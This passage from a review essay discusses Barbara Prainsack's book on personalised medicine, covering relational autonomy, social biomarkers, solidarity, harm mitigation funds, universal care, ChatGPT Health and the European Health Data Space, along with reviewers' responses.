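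Patients' experience also bears on what counts as disease. *Justice and Solidarity in Post genomic Post personalized Times* quotes Lukas Engelmann's review of *Deep Medicine*, Topol's 2019 book on AI. Engelmann argues that nobody can distinguish the normal from the pathological without considering how a person experiences their body in their own surroundings.

Developers can build that experience into software if they choose to. Kenis mentions research by Pierson and colleagues (2021) on knee pain, which Black patients in their data reported more often than white patients whose X-rays looked equally bad. The radiologists' standard measure of arthritis explained only 9% of this gap. Pierson's team trained a neural network on the same kind of X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of a radiologist's grade. Its predictions explained 43% of the gap, so the X-rays contained signs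 of pain that the standard measure had missed. Although the network is a black box that outputs a number, it supported patients' reports where the standard measure had not, because the researchers chose to predict those reports.

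## What did Prainsack propose instead, and what did reviewers make of the book?

Following feminist philosophers who write about "relational autonomy", Prainsack bases her proposals on the idea that people become who they are through their relations with others. She argues that Western medical law and ethics instead treat people as separate individuals who ideally decide for themselves and pursue their own interests, and that personalised medicine based on this view is likely to push more duties and costs onto patients.

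End-of-life decisions show what difference this makes. The rules on informed consent assume that one person decides. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer is choosing between dying at home and dying in a hospice. She talks to her husband, who can no longer lift her, and worries about what her daughter will remember. For Prainsack, this concern for her family is part of what the woman wants, whereas a strict individualist would count it as outside pressure on her choice. Prainsack cites the anthropologists Barbara Koenig and Jan Gates-Williams, who found in the 1990s that hospital protocols could clash with families' customs and hurt patients, relatives and staff.

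Prainsack's practical advice is cautious. The decision to consent should stay with the patient, because a family or community that decides for its members may follow the most powerful of them. Hospitals should treat the conversations before consent as a normal part of deciding, and patients should be able to ask for certain people to join the care team. Many defenders of individual autonomy could accept all of this, so they disagree with her less about practice than about philosophy.

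The anthropologist Bob Simpson replied to Prainsack with the views of two South Asian physicians and pointed out that ideas of duty and care differ between cultures. This makes her premise that relationships matter harder to apply, because a hospital still has to find out which relationships matter to each patient, and how much.

### Social biomarkers

Prainsack wants care to take account of what matters to a patient, alongside clinical measurements. She calls these personal factors *social biomarkers*, and they include habits, emotions and shared experiences. A man with glioblastoma, for example, might care most about being able to follow a conversation, and refuse a treatment that would lengthen his life but leave him confused. Prainsack also wants health systems to consider social biomarkers when they assess and pay for care.

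In *Review of Personalized Medicine*, Nadine Levin says she thinks the book is not critical enough about how institutions would record them. Like Kenis, she worries that measurement favours whatever is easy to quantify. Hospitals also often link data on patients' experience directly to business results, which leaves their incentives unchanged. Levin suggests a more radical book would have questioned the value medicine places on quantitative data in general.

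Prainsack partly answers Levin's objection by asking for "thick descriptions", or detailed narratives, as well as digital data. A social biomarker therefore need not be a number. A nurse can write the man's wish in his notes in one sentence. But an insurer that pays hospitals for respecting patients' wishes will want to check how often they do so, and will probably ask for a score. So Levin's objection applies mainly to tying payment to social biomarkers.

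### Solidarity and its three tiers

Prainsack argues that if people depend on one another, medicine should support the ways they help one another, which she calls solidarity. She defines solidarity as practices in which people show that they will bear costs for others in whom they "recognize similarity in a relevant respect" (p. 152, quoted by Ayo Wahlberg in *Justice and Solidarity in Post genomic Post personalized Times*).

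In *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity*, Prainsack and Buyx (2016) explain the parts of this definition. The costs can be money, time, effort or emotion, and range from giving up a seat on the bus to donating an organ. The relevant similarity depends on the situation. A student who remembers dreading an exam may help an anxious colleague study for it, even if they disagree about religion and politics. Charity differs from solidarity because it is based on the difference between people who have plenty and people in need.

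Helpers may also benefit themselves. Prainsack takes an example from Marie-Andrée Jacob's ethnography of organ donation in Israel. Sandra, an American Christian, read about an Israeli man with kidney disease, felt that God was asking her to give him a kidney, and did so. The hospital committee approved the donation as altruistic, yet giving the kidney also made Sandra profoundly happy. Prainsack concludes that the law should stop trying to separate selfless donors from self-interested ones. She favours national schemes that treat everyone as a donor after death unless they opt out.

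Solidarity has three tiers. The first is help between individuals, such as the student and the colleague. The second is such help once it has become normal within a group. The third consists of laws, contracts and administrative rules, such as those that make healthy people pay towards the care of the sick in European welfare states. Practices often begin informally and later become formal rules, though many never do.

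Prainsack and Buyx stress that similarity is subjective and that politics can change what people see. People will notice how immigrants differ from them if politicians keep talking about what immigrants cost, but will notice what they share if politicians talk about how hard immigrants work. This is realistic, but it means that a group nobody identifies with may get no help. In *Socializing Data Value*, Prainsack (2021) calls justice and solidarity "necessary complements of each other". This suggests a remedy, since a claim of justice does not depend on anyone's fellow feeling.

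Chiapperino and Panese suggest in *Experimenting with solidarity in biomedicine*, their reply to a related chapter by Prainsack, that solidarity may already exist in researchers' daily work. Some institutions, for instance, consider a donor's vulnerable relatives when deciding which genetic results to return, although the law does not require it. Chiapperino and Panese wonder whether spreading such habits would do more good than promoting solidarity as a principle. Their suggestion fits Prainsack's view that solidarity is something people do. But voluntary habits can disappear when a project changes hands or runs short of money, which is a good reason to want rules as well.

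### Collective oversight and harm mitigation

Prainsack applies the same view of persons to data. A woman's record of breast cancer also contains information about her daughter's risk. The daughter is a *secondary data subject*, a person the data relate to even though they came from someone else. Drawing on the legal scholar Mark Taylor, Prainsack points out that such people have far fewer privacy protections than the person who supplied the data. Giving the mother more control over her own record would not help the daughter. Prainsack therefore wants more public ownership and oversight of health data, in addition to individual rights.

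Prainsack and Buyx add that nobody can sort data in advance into harmless and sensitive kinds. Even a postcode or a shopping habit can mark someone as a patient who is likely to be expensive. They would judge each use of data by its purpose:

- A use is in the public interest if it will plausibly bring clear benefits to many patients, to society or to future generations, and will not significantly harm any person or group. One example is studying what patients who recover quickly from an operation have in common. Researchers could do this under broad consent, with an independent board overseeing them.
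- Targeted marketing is not in the public interest, so it would not get this easier access.

Data holders would also have to make it harder to re-identify people, whatever the purpose. Prainsack and Buyx propose *harm mitigation funds* for people who still come to harm. People independent of the organisation using the data would run each fund and hear appeals, including those from secondary data subjects. They could pay compensation, arrange a public apology or tell the organisation what to change, even if nobody had broken a law. The money would come from taxes or a small part of a project's or institution's budget. Applicants would keep all their legal rights.

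The idea later grew into "Harm Mitigation Bodies". *Big Data Governance Needs More Collective Responsibility* (McMahon, Buyx and Prainsack, 2020) describes these as a place to turn for people who have no suitable legal remedy. The bodies would also find out how common and how serious such harms are.

Blum and Surkan doubt that the funds could effectively prevent discrimination on grounds of health. Suppose an insurer charges the daughter more because of a risk score based partly on her mother's illness. A fund could compensate her, but only if she learned about the score and could make a plausible case that it had raised her premium. Most people never see such scores. The funding model would also do little to deter the insurer, since a project would pay the same small share of its budget however much harm it did. A charge that rose with the number of successful appeals would be a stronger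 deterrent.

Prainsack and Buyx say that the funds should complement the law, and feedback to regulators might prevent some later harm. But anti-discrimination law and the boards that approve data use would still have to prevent most harm, so Blum and Surkan are right that the funds are not enough on their own.

### Affordable care for all

Prainsack writes that personalised medicine "requires more solidarity, not less" (p. 177, quoted in Wahlberg), and she calls for universal and affordable health care. She reasons that if each person's well-being depends on that of others, everyone has an interest in meeting everyone's basic needs, and health is among the most basic. She does not rely on an individual right to health that people could enforce in court, because those who are already privileged would be better at enforcing it.

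This argument gives societies a reason to provide care but does not settle how much to provide. Braun (2025), in *How predictive medicine leads to solidarity gaps in health*, warns that precision medicine may fragment solidarity because its costs vary so much and it prioritises cancer over other life-threatening diseases. A universal system would still have to decide whether to buy a very expensive cancer drug for a few patients or spend the money on something else.

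Reviewers were more concerned about the United States. Blum and Surkan think the book treats entrenched political and economic differences between America and Europe too lightly. Prainsack's rational list of the benefits of universal coverage struck "discordant notes" with them, and they doubt that her European examples, such as the EU's data protection law, are immediately useful elsewhere. Wahlberg also finds the comparison between the two continents underdeveloped. Since universal care is unlikely in the United States, he asks whether Americans could practise some other form of solidarity.

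The 348 patients who tested lithium through PatientsLikeMe suggest that people can practise solidarity without a national health system. They took on risk and effort that could help others with ALS as well as themselves. Before the book appeared, Prainsack and Buyx had also argued that solidarity could guide policy on both sides of the Atlantic, and a single American hospital could set up a harm mitigation fund. But the two scholars concede that such practices hang "in thin air" and are unlikely to spread without political and economic structures to support them.

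Prainsack returned to the American problem as a co-author of an article on ChatGPT Health, a feature that lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI launched it in January 2026, just after enhanced federal subsidies for health insurance expired. The Urban Institute had estimated that the expiry would leave 4.8 million more people uninsured that year. In the article, *Solidarity or Segregation*, Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues (2026) fear that the chatbot will seem to meet the needs of people without care, and so make politicians less likely to pay for clinics, staff and insurance. They use "solidarity gap" for the distance between the ideal of shared responsibility for health and the uneven support people get.

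They still want universal access, but they also propose measures that the United States could adopt without it, including mobile clinics, compulsory rural training for medical students, levies on companies that profit from health data, and harm mitigation bodies. These proposals are the most concrete answer in Prainsack's work to Wahlberg's question.

The evidence for their fears is mixed. They cite a test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, telling people with conditions such as diabetic ketoacidosis to seek care within a day or two. This fault is serious, but developers can fix it in later versions. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about political complacency is a prediction. OpenAI reported that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT took place outside clinic hours, so for many users the alternative at that moment may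 have been no advice.

### Prediction and the new European rules

Universal systems have problems too. Braun points out that they assume nobody knows whether or when they will need care. That uncertainty gives everyone a reason to contribute, and AI that forecasts disease would reduce it. He imagines a person with no symptoms who learns that they have a 70% chance of developing dementia within six months. Most health systems pay for treatment once somebody has symptoms and a diagnosis, so they would have to decide whether a forecast is enough. Braun thinks patients should be able to refuse forecasts, and that health institutions should define which ones they will ignore and which, if any, they may share with insurers.

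His argument exposes a weakness in Prainsack's definition of solidarity. People who learn that their risks are very different may stop seeing one another as similar, and those with good forecasts may resent paying for the rest. The article on ChatGPT Health bases solidarity on every person's vulnerability to disease or injury, which is a better basis because even someone with an excellent forecast can have an accident.

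Braun also complained that solidarity was "notably absent" from the debates on the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health records. The regulation came into force in March 2025, and its rules on research use will mostly apply from 2029. The rules themselves go some way towards Prainsack's proposals. Researchers will apply to public bodies for access to data, and may not use it for marketing or to deny people insurance. People can also opt out, though Prainsack considers this kind of individual control insufficient by itself. They can claim compensation if somebody breaks the rules, whereas harm mitigation bodies would also help people harmed by lawful use.

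In Germany, researchers have used Prainsack's later framework of "data solidarity" to study data from consumer devices such as fitness trackers. The framework calls for supporting data uses with high public value and low risk, requiring steps to reduce harm where value and risk are both high, and returning part of companies' profits to the public. *Consumer health technology data in the German healthcare system* reports that even supporting the high-value, low-risk uses is proving difficult. Companies collect a lot of data, but access is patchy, and the national electronic patient record, which might provide a common infrastructure, has been slow to arrive.

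### What the reviewers thought

Most reviewers admired the book, including those who objected to parts of it. Blum and Surkan call it "a significant work" that would open the eyes of American students. They disclose that Blum had reviewed the manuscript for NYU Press and that Surkan represents participants on the steering committee of the All of Us programme. They still criticise the book's proposals.

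Neuhaus (2018), in *Personalized Medicine Is the Postgenomic Condition*, discussed the book together with Jenny Reardon's *The Postgenomic Condition*, a study of genomics after the Human Genome Project. Neuhaus opened with Obama's remark that precision medicine "only works if we collect enough information first", and argued that Prainsack and Reardon both show that the appeals to justice and empowerment behind this collecting are often superficial. Neuhaus also noted that Prainsack had read widely, citing nearly seven hundred sources, two thirds of them published since 2010.

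Anne Kerr, in *New Genetics and Society* (2018), wrote that Prainsack provides "an invaluable guide" to the growing responsibilities that come with being "empowered" by one's data. Kerr stressed that social and economic inequalities affect who can take on these responsibilities and who benefits. The publisher's page quotes similar praise from other reviews. *Health Affairs* found the synthesis of evidence on patient engagement "quite compelling", and *Social Forces* called the book ambitious and provocative. Publishers choose favourable extracts, so these are a poor guide to any reservations the reviewers had. The page also includes endorsements, which carry less weight than independent reviews, from Adele Clarke and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who calls the book "a must-read".

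The reviewers disagree about what kind of research the book contains. Wahlberg describes it as multi-sited ethnography (fieldwork in several places) based on specialist conferences, interviews with experts, and documents. Levin calls the analysis "sociological rather than ethnographic" and says anthropologists might see this as its biggest shortcoming, because readers have to rely on Prainsack's interpretation without seeing enough of the evidence to judge it.

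Wahlberg and Levin disagree partly because Wahlberg describes how Prainsack gathered material, while Levin describes how she presents it. Levin's description gives readers a better idea of what to expect, since the book relies mainly on existing studies. Using existing studies is a reasonable way to argue for harm mitigation or universal care, but it works less well for claims about how people experience new technology, such as those about radiologists.
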